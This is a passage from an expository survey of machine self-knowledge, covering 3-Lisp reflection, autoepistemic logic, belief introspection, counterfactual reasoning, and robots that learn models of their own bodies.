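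Such a program can therefore plausibly stop, though it may not always do so. Batali planned to find out by experiment which responses a programmer has to build in.

### 3-Lisp: procedures that run one level up

Lisp, the programming language McCarthy invented in 1958, was already well suited to programs that handle other programs, because a Lisp program is a list and Lisp is good at taking lists apart. Smith thought a program needed more than this to reason about itself. He presented 3-Lisp in his thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), and explained what was missing in a shorter paper, *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984).

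Smith asked readers to imagine capsizing a canoe in difficult rapids and swimming ashore to work out what went wrong. You need a description of what you were doing when you capsized, since a general description of yourself would not help. Your conclusions must also change how you paddle, or they are useless. And you need to stand far enough from the water to think but close enough to see what happened. A reflective program likewise needs an account of itself, a causal connection in both directions between that account and what the program is doing, and a suitable vantage point.

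3-Lisp provides all three by giving a program access to its interpreter. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program piece by piece. As it works, the interpreter described in 3-Lisp keeps track of three things:

- **The expression** is the piece of the program that it is working on.
- **The environment** records what each name currently stands for.
- **The continuation** is what remains to be done with the result.

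Suppose the interpreter is working out `(+ 1 (* width 2))` and has reached `width`. The expression is `width`, the environment may record that `width` is 75, and the continuation is to double the result, add 1, and run the rest of the program.

A program normally can't access these. In 3-Lisp, a programmer can write a reflective procedure, which runs as if it were part of the interpreter and receives all three. The example below, in slightly simplified notation, handles McCarthy's case of a program that checks whether it has a piece of information and asks for it if it doesn't. It assumes the programmer has already written `bound?`, which checks whether a name has a value, and `ask-reception`.

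```
(define room-or-ask
  (lambda reflect [[name] env cont]     ; expression, environment, continuation
    (if (bound? name env)               ; does the name have a value?
        (normalise name env cont)       ; yes: let the interpreter carry on
        (cont (ask-reception name)))))  ; no: ask, then resume with the answer
```

The robot's program can now contain `(room-or-ask parcel-17-room)`. An ordinary procedure would not work, because Lisp finds the values of a procedure's inputs before it starts the procedure, so the program would stop with an error if `parcel-17-room` had no value. The reflective procedure receives the name itself and looks it up in the environment. If there is no value, it has the robot ask at reception and passes the answer to the continuation, so the rest of the program runs as if the room number had been set from the start.

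The same access lets a procedure change what the program does next. If `room-or-ask` never used `cont`, the robot would abandon whatever it was going to do with the room number. The procedure could also give the interpreter a different environment, in which the name stands for another room. Programmers can therefore add features that a language's designers usually have to build in, such as debugging tools or commands for escaping from the middle of a calculation. A conventional debugger also shows the state of a running program and allows changes to it, but its user is normally a person rather than the program itself.

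A reflective procedure is itself 3-Lisp code, so a second interpreter, one level above the first, has to run it. The second interpreter is also a 3-Lisp program, so it needs a third, and so on without end. Each level can in principle examine the one below.

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but it doesn't have to. Above some level, every interpreter in the tower is running an exact copy of itself, which has no effect the program could detect, so the computer skips those levels and runs only the lowest one it needs. When the robot's program calls `room-or-ask`, the computer moves up a level, to an interpreter that has not been running. It has to construct the state this interpreter would have been in if it had been running from the start. As Batali explains, this is possible because Smith had worked out which states the interpreter could be in at the moment a program reflects.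 If `room-or-ask` called another reflective procedure, the computer would move up again, but a program that finishes can do this only finitely many times.

Smith compared reflection with recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. Recursion also looks viciously circular at first, yet programmers use it every day without knowing much of the mathematics behind it. He hoped reflection would become just as ordinary.

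### Batali's case for introspection

In *Computational Introspection*, Batali (1983) discussed the three systems together because in each, a program can manipulate representations of its own workings and current situation. He argued that an intelligent agent needs this ability because without it, the agent cannot even represent some of the problems it has to solve.

Suppose a delivery robot plans each route for ten minutes to save one minute of driving. The routes are fine, so the robot cannot describe the problem in terms of corridors and doors. It needs a way to refer to its own planning and how long it takes.

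Batali concluded that an agent should have an explicit theory of how and why actions achieve its goals. The theory would also be the agent's program, so the agent would both follow it and be able to reason about it. In his 1985 proposal, he added the practical argument that AI programs often searched through huge numbers of possibilities when it would have been better to restate the problem so that it needed less searching. Programmers did this all the time, but for a program to do it, he wrote, "programs must become programmers", with themselves as one of their subjects.

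The argument is right that a program cannot reason about a problem it cannot represent. But a programmer who foresees the robot's long planning times can give it a time limit, and the robot then needs no theory of its own planning. Introspection is most useful for problems nobody foresaw, where the program has to recognize from its own state that something is wrong.

FOL and 3-Lisp, the two systems that ran, gave a program little help in noticing that it was repeating itself. 3-Lisp gives a program its environment and continuation, but a continuation describes what the program still has to do, not what it has already tried. A robot at a locked door could have the same continuation on its fortieth attempt as on its first. A programmer would still have to write the code that records and compares attempts. FOL could have used a statement in META about proofs that keep going over the same steps,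 but someone would have had to think of it and type it in. Doyle's program did not exist, but he said more about what a program should look for, such as reasons that no longer hold and skills that don't work as intended.

None of the three systems dealt with perception, because Doyle and Smith both left sensors out of their accounts and users interacted with FOL by keyboard.

By 1985, Batali still favoured introspection but was unimpressed by the evidence for it. He wrote that interest in "meta" reasoning was strong in AI but "almost completely unjustified by the performance of any program which uses it". That was a little harsh, since in the same proposal he credited systems by Randall Davis and Michael Genesereth with showing how powerful even simple introspective abilities can be. He partly blamed the lack of a careful account of what meta-level reasoning is and how it relates to other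 reasoning.

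## Working out what one does not know: autoepistemic logic

Batali wanted a careful account of meta-level reasoning. In the same year, Robert Moore of SRI International, a research institute in California, published such an account of a narrow but common kind of this reasoning, in which people draw conclusions from their own ignorance.

Moore's example was his belief that he had no older brother. He believed that he would know if he had one, and he knew of none, so he concluded that he had none without being told or piecing it together from evidence. Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, called this autoepistemic reasoning and gave it a formal logic. The final report of his project, *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* by Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985), reprints the paper with related work from SRI.

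A delivery robot could reason the same way: "If the third floor were closed today, I would have been told. I have not been told, so it is open."

### Ignorance as evidence

Moore distinguished this from default reasoning, which draws a plausible conclusion from incomplete evidence. He was an MIT graduate, so if he had believed that most MIT graduates are eldest sons, he could have guessed that he was one too. That guess might be wrong even if the belief about MIT graduates is right. In the autoepistemic argument, Moore concludes that he has no older brother because he would know about one if he had one, and he knows of none. That conclusion can be wrong only if one of the premises is false.

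Default and autoepistemic reasoning are both nonmonotonic, which means that new facts can lead a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion. A default conclusion is tentative from the start, whereas an autoepistemic conclusion depends on a statement like "I know of no brother", which refers to whatever the speaker believes at the time. Moore compared such a statement to "I am hungry", which can be true when a person says it before lunch and false when they say it afterwards.

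### An operator for "I believe"

Moore's logic starts from ordinary propositional logic, in which letters stand for whole sentences, ¬ means "not" and → means "if ... then". Moore added an operator L, so that Lp means "I believe p". T is the set of everything the agent believes, and Lp is true exactly when p is in T.

Autoepistemic logic is about belief rather than knowledge because an agent can't always tell what it doesn't know. A robot that wrongly believes a door is open does not know that it is, but the robot would not discover this by examining its own beliefs.

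Following a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, Moore set three conditions for the beliefs of an ideally rational agent:

1. T contains every logical consequence of its members.
2. For every sentence p that the agent believes, T also contains Lp.
3. For every sentence p that the agent doesn't believe, T contains ¬Lp.

A set that meets these conditions is stable, because the agent has no further conclusions to draw. A consistent stable set can't contain the sentence "The door is locked, but I don't believe that it is." Condition 1 would put both "the door is locked" and "I don't believe that the door is locked" in T, and condition 2 would add "I believe that the door is locked", which contradicts the second of these. An earlier nonmonotonic logic by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle had no equivalent of condition 2, so it allowed an agent to believe this sentence.

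Stability is not enough, because a robot could have a stable set of beliefs that includes a fire in the basement for which it has no evidence. Moore therefore also required the beliefs to be grounded in the agent's premises, A. Together, the requirements amount to one equation:

T = all logical consequences of A ∪ {Lp : p is in T} ∪ {¬Lp : p is not in T}

(The symbol ∪ means that the sets are combined.) A set T that satisfies the equation is a stable expansion of A. T is called a fixed point because it appears on both sides. You can test a guess at T by writing down what the agent would believe about its own beliefs if the guess were right, adding the premises, and drawing all the consequences. If the result is the set you guessed, it is a stable expansion. The guess only has to specify the beliefs that don't involve L, since Moore proved that these determine all the others.

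### Two small theories

Let p be "I have an older brother", and let the only premise be p → Lp, "If I have an older brother, I believe that I do." There are two guesses to test:

- **T contains p.** This adds Lp. But p does not follow from Lp and p → Lp, since both could be true of someone who wrongly believes he has a brother. The guess fails.
- **T does not contain p.** This adds ¬Lp, which together with the premise implies ¬p. If the guess includes ¬p, it comes back unchanged, so it succeeds.

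The theory therefore has one stable expansion, in which Moore believes that he has no older brother. If his mother then tells him that he has one, p becomes a second premise, and the only stable expansion now contains p instead of ¬p. The first premise is true of his new beliefs, although it was false of his old ones.

In the second theory, p stands for "the lift is working", and the only premise is Lp → p, which means "If I believe that the lift is working, then it is working."

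- **T contains p.** This adds Lp, which together with the premise implies p. The guess succeeds.
- **T does not contain p.** This adds ¬Lp, and nothing now implies p. The guess succeeds too, and the robot has no opinion about the lift.

This theory has two stable expansions. In one, the robot believes that the lift is working only because it believes so, which means that a belief can be grounded in Moore's sense without any evidence for it. In the other, the robot has no opinion about the lift, but the logic gives no reason to prefer that expansion. Moore warned that an agent that assumes it is infallible is "liable to believe anything".

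Oddly, every stable set contains Lp → p for every sentence p. If the agent believes p, the statement follows from p, and if not, it follows from ¬Lp. It is harmless as a conclusion, because by then the agent has already settled whether to believe p. It causes trouble only as a premise. McDermott had used it as a premise in his later logics, and Moore showed that this was why the strongest of them had stopped being nonmonotonic. (The soundness schema has the same form, with "can prove" in place of "believe", and leads to trouble of its own.)

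David Israel, who worked on the same project, thought that a rational agent should not accept Lp → p for all its beliefs even as a conclusion, since it is irrational to think that one is never mistaken. He proposed a weaker logic, which guarantees only that an agent that believes p does not also believe that it doesn't believe p.

Some theories have no stable expansion. One example is ¬Lp → p, "If I don't believe that the lift is working, then it is." If the robot doesn't believe that the lift is working, the premise implies that it is, so the robot should believe it. But once the robot believes it, the premise no longer gives it any reason to.

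Moore presented his logic as a standard for ideal reasoners with unlimited time and memory. The equation can be used to test a guess, but it gives no procedure for finding a solution. An ordinary theorem prover can keep every conclusion it reaches, while a program that concludes something from the absence of p may have to retract it if it later derives p. Moore later described stable sets using possible worlds, which lets a program check every candidate when there are finitely many basic sentences. Checking them all is feasible only for tiny theories, because even ten basic sentences allow 1,024 possible worlds, and the number of sets of those worlds has more than 300 digits.

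### Konolige's chess players

Kurt Konolige, a colleague of Moore's, objected to the assumption in condition 1 that an agent believes everything its beliefs imply. In *Belief and Incompleteness*, he illustrated the problem with two programs about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and it does. The first then points out that the second must also know whether White can force a win, because chess is a finite game and the rules determine the answer. The second thinks this over and agrees, and they conclude that there is no reason to play.

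Both programs are mistaken about their own knowledge. Neither knows whether White can force a win, because no computer could search all the possible games.

*A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) proposed a more realistic model. An agent has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, and it believes whatever the rules can derive from the base set. The rules need not derive everything that follows logically. A chess program's rules might cover only a few moves ahead. The program would then believe that it can force checkmate in two moves when it can, but have no belief about whether White can always win.

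Konolige also described agents whose limits have nothing to do with computing time. A student who has never learned to subtract the same number from both sides of an equation can't solve x + a = b, however long they try. Other agents fail because they have set aside a fact that turns out to matter.

In *A Computational Theory of Belief Introspection*, Konolige (1985) sought a theory that would describe how agents introspect on their own beliefs and give engineers an effective way to add introspection to robots. In the deduction model, "I believe p" is true if the robot's rules can derive p from its base set of beliefs, and "I don't believe p" is true if they can't. A single derivation of p establishes the first statement, but the second depends on everything the rules can derive.

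For this reason, an ordinary inference rule can't produce "I don't believe p". An ordinary rule takes a few sentences as input, and its conclusion still follows if the robot learns more. Konolige solved this by allowing special rules that take the agent's whole base set and its other rules as input.

An agent also needs some way to stop looking for an answer. Konolige described a man trying to work out the colour of a spot on his own forehead. The man wonders whether there is a mirror, but there isn't, and then whether his brother wrote the colour on a slip of paper, but there is no slip and his brother is in Babylon. If he keeps thinking of new possibilities, he will never conclude that he doesn't know the colour. Konolige suggested specifying which facts the agent may use for a given question, although this can exclude a fact that would have answered it.

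The deduction model avoids the chess players' mistake, but a designer has to choose the rules and therefore decide in advance what the robot will miss. The model also assumes that the robot applies its rules until they yield nothing new, so it only approximates a robot that stops when its time runs out.

### Why ignorance is hard to prove

Suppose someone asks a delivery robot for Ana's telephone number, and the robot finds no entry for it in its memory. The number might still follow from other facts, such as a rule for assigning numbers to offices, so the robot also has to show that it can't work the number out.

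McCarthy used a telephone number to explain why this is difficult. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies everything. Suppose the robot believes both that a door is locked and that it isn't. From "the door is locked", it can infer "the door is locked or Ana's number is 4417". Since it also believes the door isn't locked, it can infer that Ana's number is 4417. It could infer any other number the same way.

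A robot with inconsistent beliefs can derive every sentence. If there is even one sentence it can't derive, its beliefs are consistent. So when a robot proves that it does not follow from its beliefs that Ana's number is 4417, it also proves that its beliefs are consistent.

Many robots can't prove, from their beliefs alone, that Ana's number does not follow from those beliefs. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out when the beliefs form a consistent theory whose axioms a program can list and that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. No such theory can prove its own consistency.

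Moore's logic avoids this problem because its propositional language is too weak for the theorem to apply. The agent also does not have to prove ¬Lp from its premises, because a stable expansion by definition contains ¬Lp whenever it does not contain p.

### McCarthy's way round

McCarthy's solution was to prove the weaker statement "If my beliefs are consistent, then Ana's number does not follow from them." He took the idea from Gödel, who showed in 1940 that adding two disputed principles, the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, to the other axioms of set theory creates no contradiction unless those axioms were already inconsistent. This kind of result is called relative consistency.

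The proof for the robot can be short. Suppose its language contains the name "Ana's number", but none of its facts contains that name. Suppose also that the facts imply "Ana's number is 4417". Replacing "Ana's number" with "4418" throughout the derivation leaves the starting facts unchanged, because the name does not appear in them, and keeps each step valid. The result is a derivation of "4418 is 4417". But the robot's arithmetic implies that these numbers are different, so its beliefs are inconsistent. Therefore, if its beliefs are consistent, they do not imply that Ana's number is 4417.

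McCarthy expected most of the cases that matter in AI to be much simpler than Gödel's. In *Autocircumscription*, Perlis also started from consistency and developed a method that sometimes lets a program compute that a sentence is not among its conclusions.

The weakness of McCarthy's approach is that it depends on the robot's beliefs being consistent, which the robot can assume but can't prove. A robot that has collected thousands of facts from dozens of people probably has a contradiction somewhere, and then it can't conclude anything about Ana's number from the proof. The robot also needs a suitable proof for each thing it doesn't know, and these are harder to find when its facts are relevant to the question but don't settle it.

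### Asking a question that always gets an answer

A robot can avoid the problem by giving "I don't know" a weaker meaning. *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2000) counts as beliefs only what an agent can see to be true without conscious effort. Most people would say they have always known that Copenhagen is north of Rome, even if they had never thought about it. They would not say they have always known that 97 is prime, because they have to work it out.

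Kaplan and Schubert's model gives each agent a "belief machine" with two operations. TELL gives the machine a new sentence, which it may accept or reject. ASK checks whether the machine believes a sentence. The machine may reason before it answers, but it must always return "yes" or "no" in a finite time. The agent believes exactly those sentences for which ASK returns "yes".

Schubert later applied this to introspection. To find out whether it knows p, a robot runs ASK on p. If the answer is "no", it concludes that it doesn't know p. The robot doesn't have to prove anything about what follows from its beliefs, so Gödel's theorem is no obstacle.

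Kaplan and Schubert described a simple machine that stores a list of statements. ASK returns "yes" to a simple question only if a single stored statement covers it, in the way that "the door is locked" covers "the door is locked or the lift is broken". Suppose a robot with this machine learns three things, in this order:

1. The door is locked.
2. The door is not locked, or the lobby is closed.
3. The lobby is not closed.

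These statements contradict each other. Before accepting the third, the robot checks whether it already believes that the lobby is closed. It finds no single statement that covers this, so it adds the third to the list. The robot's beliefs are now inconsistent, and in ordinary logic they imply that Ana's number is 4417. But if the robot runs ASK on that sentence, the answer is still "no", and it can truthfully report that it doesn't know the number.

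However, the machine would also have returned "no" to "Is the lobby closed?" after the second statement, although the first two statements together imply that it is closed. A robot that then told its owner "I don't know whether the lobby is closed" would be telling the truth about its belief machine, but the owner might reasonably think that it had no relevant information. A better ASK would combine the two statements, but in a sufficiently rich language, any ASK that always finishes will miss some of what the robot's beliefs imply. The robot should therefore treat a "no" as provisional. Schubert imagined a robot that says it doesn't immediately know whether 76543 is prime, thinks for a moment, and then says that it is.

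The model also has a theoretical limitation. Kaplan and Schubert proved that for some belief machines, no set of inference rules can capture everything true about the beliefs of agents that use those machines.

### Did anyone phone?

ASK can tell a robot what it doesn't know, but the robot needs further premises to conclude anything about the world. Schubert's example of the robot whose owner asks about telephone calls shows what they might be:

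1. If the phone rings while I am switched on and within earshot, I hear it.
2. If I hear the phone ring, I remember it for at least several days.
3. I was switched on and within earshot all afternoon.
4. I don't remember a call this afternoon.

Together, these premises imply that nobody phoned. The robot gets premise 3 from its record of where it has been and when it was on, and premise 4 from a memory query that returns "no".

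In Moore's logic, the single premise "If there had been a call, I would believe that there had" could replace the first three. Schubert's version gives the robot's reasons for believing that premise, so the robot can check whether they still apply.

A simpler method is to assume that a statement is false whenever the program can't derive it. According to Moore and colleagues, planning programs of the early 1980s often did this. It works well for a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed probably doesn't run. Schubert called the method "extremely hazardous" for a robot's general knowledge. The robot may never finish trying to derive the statement. The method also assumes that the robot's knowledge is complete, without stating this assumption anywhere the robot can examine it.

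A robot using Schubert's premises that had spent an hour out of earshot in the basement would find that premise 3 is false and could answer, "I don't know about the hour from two to three."

Schubert used the same approach for a question most people have never considered, whether cats have wings. The robot is familiar with cats, and it knows the major body parts of every kind of animal it is familiar with. Wings are major body parts, and it doesn't know of cats having any, so it concludes that they have none.

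He pointed out that these inferences are monotonic as long as the robot really believes the premises and has not merely assumed them. Premise 4 is about what the robot remembered when its owner asked, so it stays true even if the robot recalls a call later. If the robot discovers a call it had forgotten, it should conclude that premise 1, 2 or 3 was false.

The drawback is that somebody has to supply accurate premises about the robot's hearing, memory and movements, or the robot has to learn them. The premise about memory also has to fit the way ASK works. The robot might have stored "Ben rang at three about his parcel", but have an ASK that can't infer "somebody phoned this afternoon" from it. The robot would then wrongly tell its owner that nobody had phoned.

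## Imagining what one would perceive: MetaToto and robot self-models

Schubert's robot concluded that nobody had phoned, partly because it would have heard the phone ring if someone had. This premise is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in a situation that did not occur. A program that reasons with counterfactuals needs a way to tell which ones are true, although it can't go back and make the situation happen to check them.

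### Changing one thing and leaving the rest

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave the best-known account of counterfactuals. In their account, "If the phone had rung, I would have heard it" is true if the robot hears the phone in the possible world most like ours among those where the phone rings. McCarthy (1986), in *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories*, wrote that AI needed a better theory. A programmer who followed the Stalnaker-Lewis account literally would have to specify how to compare whole worlds, including every detail unrelated to the phone.

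McCarthy had already suggested a simpler method in his 1979 paper. He wanted to call a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different, so he had to explain when such a counterfactual is true. He proposed that it is true or false within an approximate theory, which describes one aspect of the world with a few quantities. To evaluate it, you change one quantity, keep the others as they are, and calculate the result.

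In his numerical example, a quantity u depends on three others, u = f(x, y, z). The theory includes the facts that f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. Currently x, y and z are all 1, so u is 3. Within this theory, "If x were 2, u would be 5" is true.

Someone could object that x and y are connected in the real world, so that if x were 2, y would be 3 and u would be f(2, 3, 1), which might not be 5. For example, a delivery robot might calculate that it would have arrived two minutes earlier if it had driven faster, and an engineer might reply that it would then have had to stop and recharge. McCarthy thought that if people prefer one theory strongly enough, they can treat its answer as the correct one. Otherwise, the counterfactual may have a definite truth value only within a particular theory.

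In McCarthy's everyday example, two ski instructors discuss a pupil's fall. One thinks the pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees in the turn. The other blames him for not putting his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. According to McCarthy, they can agree because they share a theory of skiing, within which the answer may be quite rigorous. They don't have to imagine a world as much like ours as possible except for the position of the pupil's knees.

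### Learning from a crash that did not happen

Costello and McCarthy later argued, in *Useful Counterfactuals* (1999), that such sentences let a program learn from experiences it "did not quite have". Suppose a driver overtakes just before the top of a hill, and nothing comes the other way. A passenger points out that if another car had come over the hill, there would have been a head-on collision. A driver who believes this will overtake more cautiously in future, without having to crash first.

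In a debate about the paper in the journal Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence, the computer scientist Judea Pearl objected that all true counterfactuals are useful, because scientific laws consist of them. Costello and McCarthy replied that a counterfactual is useful if believing it can affect behaviour. The counterfactual about the hill implies an ordinary fact, that overtaking in such conditions is unsafe. They could not see what anyone would learn from "If Caesar was in charge in Korea, he would have used catapults."

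Pearl's stronger criticism was that "change one thing and leave the rest" does not tell a program which things to leave. He proposed holding fixed the mechanisms by which some facts bring about others. His example was a firing squad that has just shot a prisoner on a captain's order. Would the prisoner still be dead if the first rifleman had not fired? Pearl's method has three steps:

1. Use what actually happened to fill in the background. The prisoner is dead, so the captain gave the order.
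2. Change the mechanism in question, so that the first rifleman no longer obeys the captain.
3. Work out the consequences. The others still fire, so the prisoner still dies.

Costello and McCarthy agreed that their theorem relating the two approaches did not explain where the separate quantities or mechanisms come from. Someone has to supply them to the program, or the program has to learn them.

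The same steps let the delivery robot predict what it would see if it turned left. It uses its present view to work out where it is, changes its turn to a left turn while keeping the building the same, and calculates the new view.

### Toto, a robot that knew only where it had been

At MIT, Lynn Andrea Stein found a way to do this last step with very little new machinery. *Imagination and Situated Cognition* (Stein, 1991) starts from Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric had described the year before. Toto had a compass and a ring of twelve ultrasonic sonars, which measure the distance to nearby objects. Its software followed Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, in which layers of simple behaviours run side by side without a central planner.

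Toto's lowest layer avoided obstacles and wandered, and together these behaviours made the robot follow walls. The next layer recognized landmarks, which were rough sonar patterns combined with a compass reading, such as "wall on the left, heading north". Whenever Toto found a new landmark, it added a node to a graph and linked that node to its neighbours. It also kept a rough measure of how far it had travelled, which helped it recognize landmarks it had already visited.

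A person could press buttons to send Toto back to a landmark. A signal then spread through the graph from that landmark's node, and Toto used it to choose its direction. Meanwhile, the lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things.

Nobody could ask Toto to go somewhere it had never been, because a destination had to be a node in the graph, and Toto could add a node only by driving there.

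### MetaToto's imagined sonar

Stein extended Toto into MetaToto, which could also add nodes for places on a floor plan. To do this, Stein gave the old software false sensor readings instead of taking the obvious approach of writing a new module to translate plans into landmarks.

MetaToto photographed a floor plan, and its software assigned it an imaginary position on the plan. To simulate a sonar, the program projected a straight ray from that position and measured the distance to the nearest wall along it. It passed the result to the same routines that handled real sonar readings. When those routines produced a command to drive forward, the program moved the imaginary position instead of the wheels and calculated a new set of readings.

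MetaToto followed the walls of the plan as Toto would have followed the walls of the building, and its landmark layer built the same kind of graph. Once the graph was complete, a person could choose any landmark in it as a destination. MetaToto then drove directly to that landmark, even though it had never been there.

The simulation was crude, with simple rays and approximate angles, but Toto didn't need precise readings because it made rough judgements such as "dangerously close", averaged its measurements over time, and constantly reconsidered what to do. Stein reported that the imagined readings differed from real ones only slightly more than two real runs differed from each other, and were good enough to build the right graph. MetaToto only had to simulate what its sensors would pick up from its imagined position, not the whole building at once.

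Stein ran MetaToto on the same hardware as Toto, but the memo gives no number of trials or success rate and no comparison with another method. It shows that the idea can work, but not how often or in how complicated a building. MetaToto could not follow spoken directions. Stein only sketched how it might, by translating "the second left" into a sequence of readings from the left sonar: short (a wall), long (an opening), short, long.

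MetaToto also could not tell the landmarks it had imagined from those it had visited. Stein presented this as a consequence of using the same machinery for both. It does no harm while the robot only has to navigate, but the robot could not determine whether it had ever been to a given place, so it would have less information about its own history than Toto did. If the floor plan was incomplete, MetaToto would add the missing landmarks as it came across them. Stein did not explain how it would remove a corridor that existed only on the plan.

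MetaToto computed what it would sense, but it had no general way to use the result as a fact about itself. The readings went straight to the landmark layer, and no other part of the program could draw conclusions from a sentence like "If I were by the lift, my left sonar would read a short distance."

### A robot that works out its own shape

Stein supplied MetaToto's knowledge of its sonars, so that knowledge would have gone out of date if one had broken. A robot that learns about its own body can detect such changes. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that did this. It had eight motorized joints, each with a sensor, and two more sensors that measured how far its main body tilted. It started with no information about how its parts fitted together.

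The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its program then searched for 15 candidate self-models that would account for the reading. Each was a simulated body with its parts in a particular arrangement. Next, the program looked for a movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most. For example, if some candidates predict that lifting a certain joint will tip the body left and others predict that it will tip right, either result will count against some of them. The robot made the movement, revised its candidates and repeated the process for 16 movements in all.

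Each prediction is a counterfactual about what the robot would perceive: "If I moved like this and my body were like that, my tilt sensors would give this reading." The program varies the movement and the body separately, as McCarthy's method requires.

Bongard and colleagues ran this procedure and two others that used random movements, 30 times each. The robot worked out the correct arrangement of its parts in 13 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for the random methods, but with so few runs that difference could be chance. The average error is better evidence, because the gap was large compared with the spread between runs. The error was 7.3 centimetres when the robot chose its movements, and 9.6 and 9.7 centimetres with the random methods.

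Even the best method got the arrangement wrong more than half the time. For the walking tests, Bongard and colleagues took the self-model from the run whose candidates agreed most closely. The program used this model to develop 30 ways of walking in simulation. When the real robot tried them, it tended to move forward, though not exactly as far as predicted. Random movements did not tend to move it forward.

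The experimenters then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot restarted its modelling from the best earlier model, but could change only the sizes of the model's parts. The shortened leg was 9.7 centimetres long, and over 30 runs the robot's estimates of its length were off by an average of 2.2 centimetres, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 centimetres for the random methods. With the new model, the robot developed a different gait and could move forward again.

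A robot can also recover from damage without a self-model, by trying movements until one works. Bongard and colleagues noted that this takes hundreds or thousands of physical tests, while their robot did most of its testing in about 250,000 simulations. The trade-off has since become less clear. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes self-modelling as needing a lot of data but coping with very large changes. Methods that adapt a robot's behaviour directly often rely on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation of the intact one.

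### From a hand to a whole body

Lipson moved to Columbia University, where his group replaced the simulated bodies with neural networks. In 2019, he and Robert Kwiatkowski let a robot arm move at random and recorded about 1,000 paths of 100 points each. According to Columbia Engineering, the self-model matched the real arm to within about four centimetres after less than 35 hours of training.

A robot that can predict only the position of its hand may still hit something with its elbow. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, therefore trained a network to predict whether any part of a robot's body would occupy a given point in space when its joints were at given angles. Five depth cameras recorded an arm in 7,888 random poses, at about eight seconds per pose. The resulting model was accurate to about 1 percent of the arm's workspace.

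In simulation, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave the arm 100 tasks in which it had to touch a target without hitting a block. The program found 95 paths that the self-model predicted would be safe, and 92 of them were safe.

The model also helped diagnose damage. The experimenters disconnected one motor, so that its joint stayed at 90 degrees, and the arm no longer looked as the model predicted. The program then searched for the joint angles that best explained the camera images. The inferred angle for that joint was about 90 degrees whatever the command had been, so the program concluded that the motor was broken. When the experimenters instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program concluded that the body's shape had changed. After about 50 new observations and eight minutes of training, the model fitted the changed body. The program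 could distinguish only these two kinds of change, and the experimenters did not test both at once.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used one ordinary camera instead of five calibrated depth cameras, which are a lot of equipment for a robot that has to look after itself. Their network learned to predict the silhouette the camera would see for any set of joint angles. They collected 12,000 images of each arm and kept 2,000 for testing. The network's predictions had lower errors than using either a random training image or the training image with the most similar joint angles as the prediction. When they fitted a bent part, the predictions no longer matched the camera's images, but retraining on new images reduced the error.

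Hu, Lin and Lipson measured the error only on flat images, so the model's accuracy in three dimensions is less certain. They also programmed in the equations for the robot's first two joints, so the robot did not learn everything from scratch. The arms stood in front of a plain background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) repeated the experiments with added noise and tested the method on another robot in cluttered scenes, with extra processing to clean up the images.

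All these cameras stood outside the robot. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, put the camera on a legged robot with 12 motors. A network took five recent images and a proposed movement and predicted how the robot's position and orientation would change. The robot compared 100 possible movements at a time and chose the best one for the task, such as walking forward or turning left. On a real floor, this method did better than the alternatives, but each method had only three trials. Unlike MetaToto, the robot predicted only where it would be after moving, not what it would sense.

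### Picking out one's own body

In most of these experiments, the robot was the only thing moving in front of the camera, so it didn't need to distinguish its own body from others. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a 29-joint humanoid robot that shared the scene with a person or an identical robot.

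The robot learned which body was its own without being told. It relied on the fact that its joint readings at any moment should match one of the bodies in view at that moment, but probably none in view at other times. It picked the right body in 99.7 percent of test images with a person, and in 99.5 percent of simulated images with an identical robot. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, two general-purpose models given the same scenes and joint angles, were right 43 to 63 percent of the time. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

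The humanoid then learned a model of the body it had picked out and used that model to reach for a small lamp. In 44 of 50 trials, its hand came within 10 centimetres, close enough to switch on the lamp. It also reached the lamp through a hole in a board in 10 of 14 settings. Picking out the right body was essential, because when the experimenters deliberately mixed up the two bodies in some of the training images, the self-model began to include parts of the other body.

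This is a practical version of McCarthy's second level of self-consciousness, where a machine has a term "I" for one object among others. The humanoid can find itself in a picture, but it has no language for making statements about itself.

### Knowledge of the body, but seldom of beliefs

In an article by Columbia Engineering, Lipson called self-modelling a primitive form of self-awareness, though trivial compared to that of humans. The models count as self-models because they represent the robot's own body and the robot uses them to plan and to detect damage. They fall short of explicit self-awareness because the robot doesn't use them in general reasoning. For example, an arm that has detected a broken motor can't conclude that it should turn down tomorrow's heavy parcels.

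Most of this knowledge is also available to outsiders, since another computer with the same images and joint readings could train the same model. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* describes an extreme case, a robot hand that has no sensors and relies on a single camera watching it from outside. The humanoid comes closer to privileged access because it uses its own joint readings to decide which body it has, but an engineer who copied those readings could do the same.

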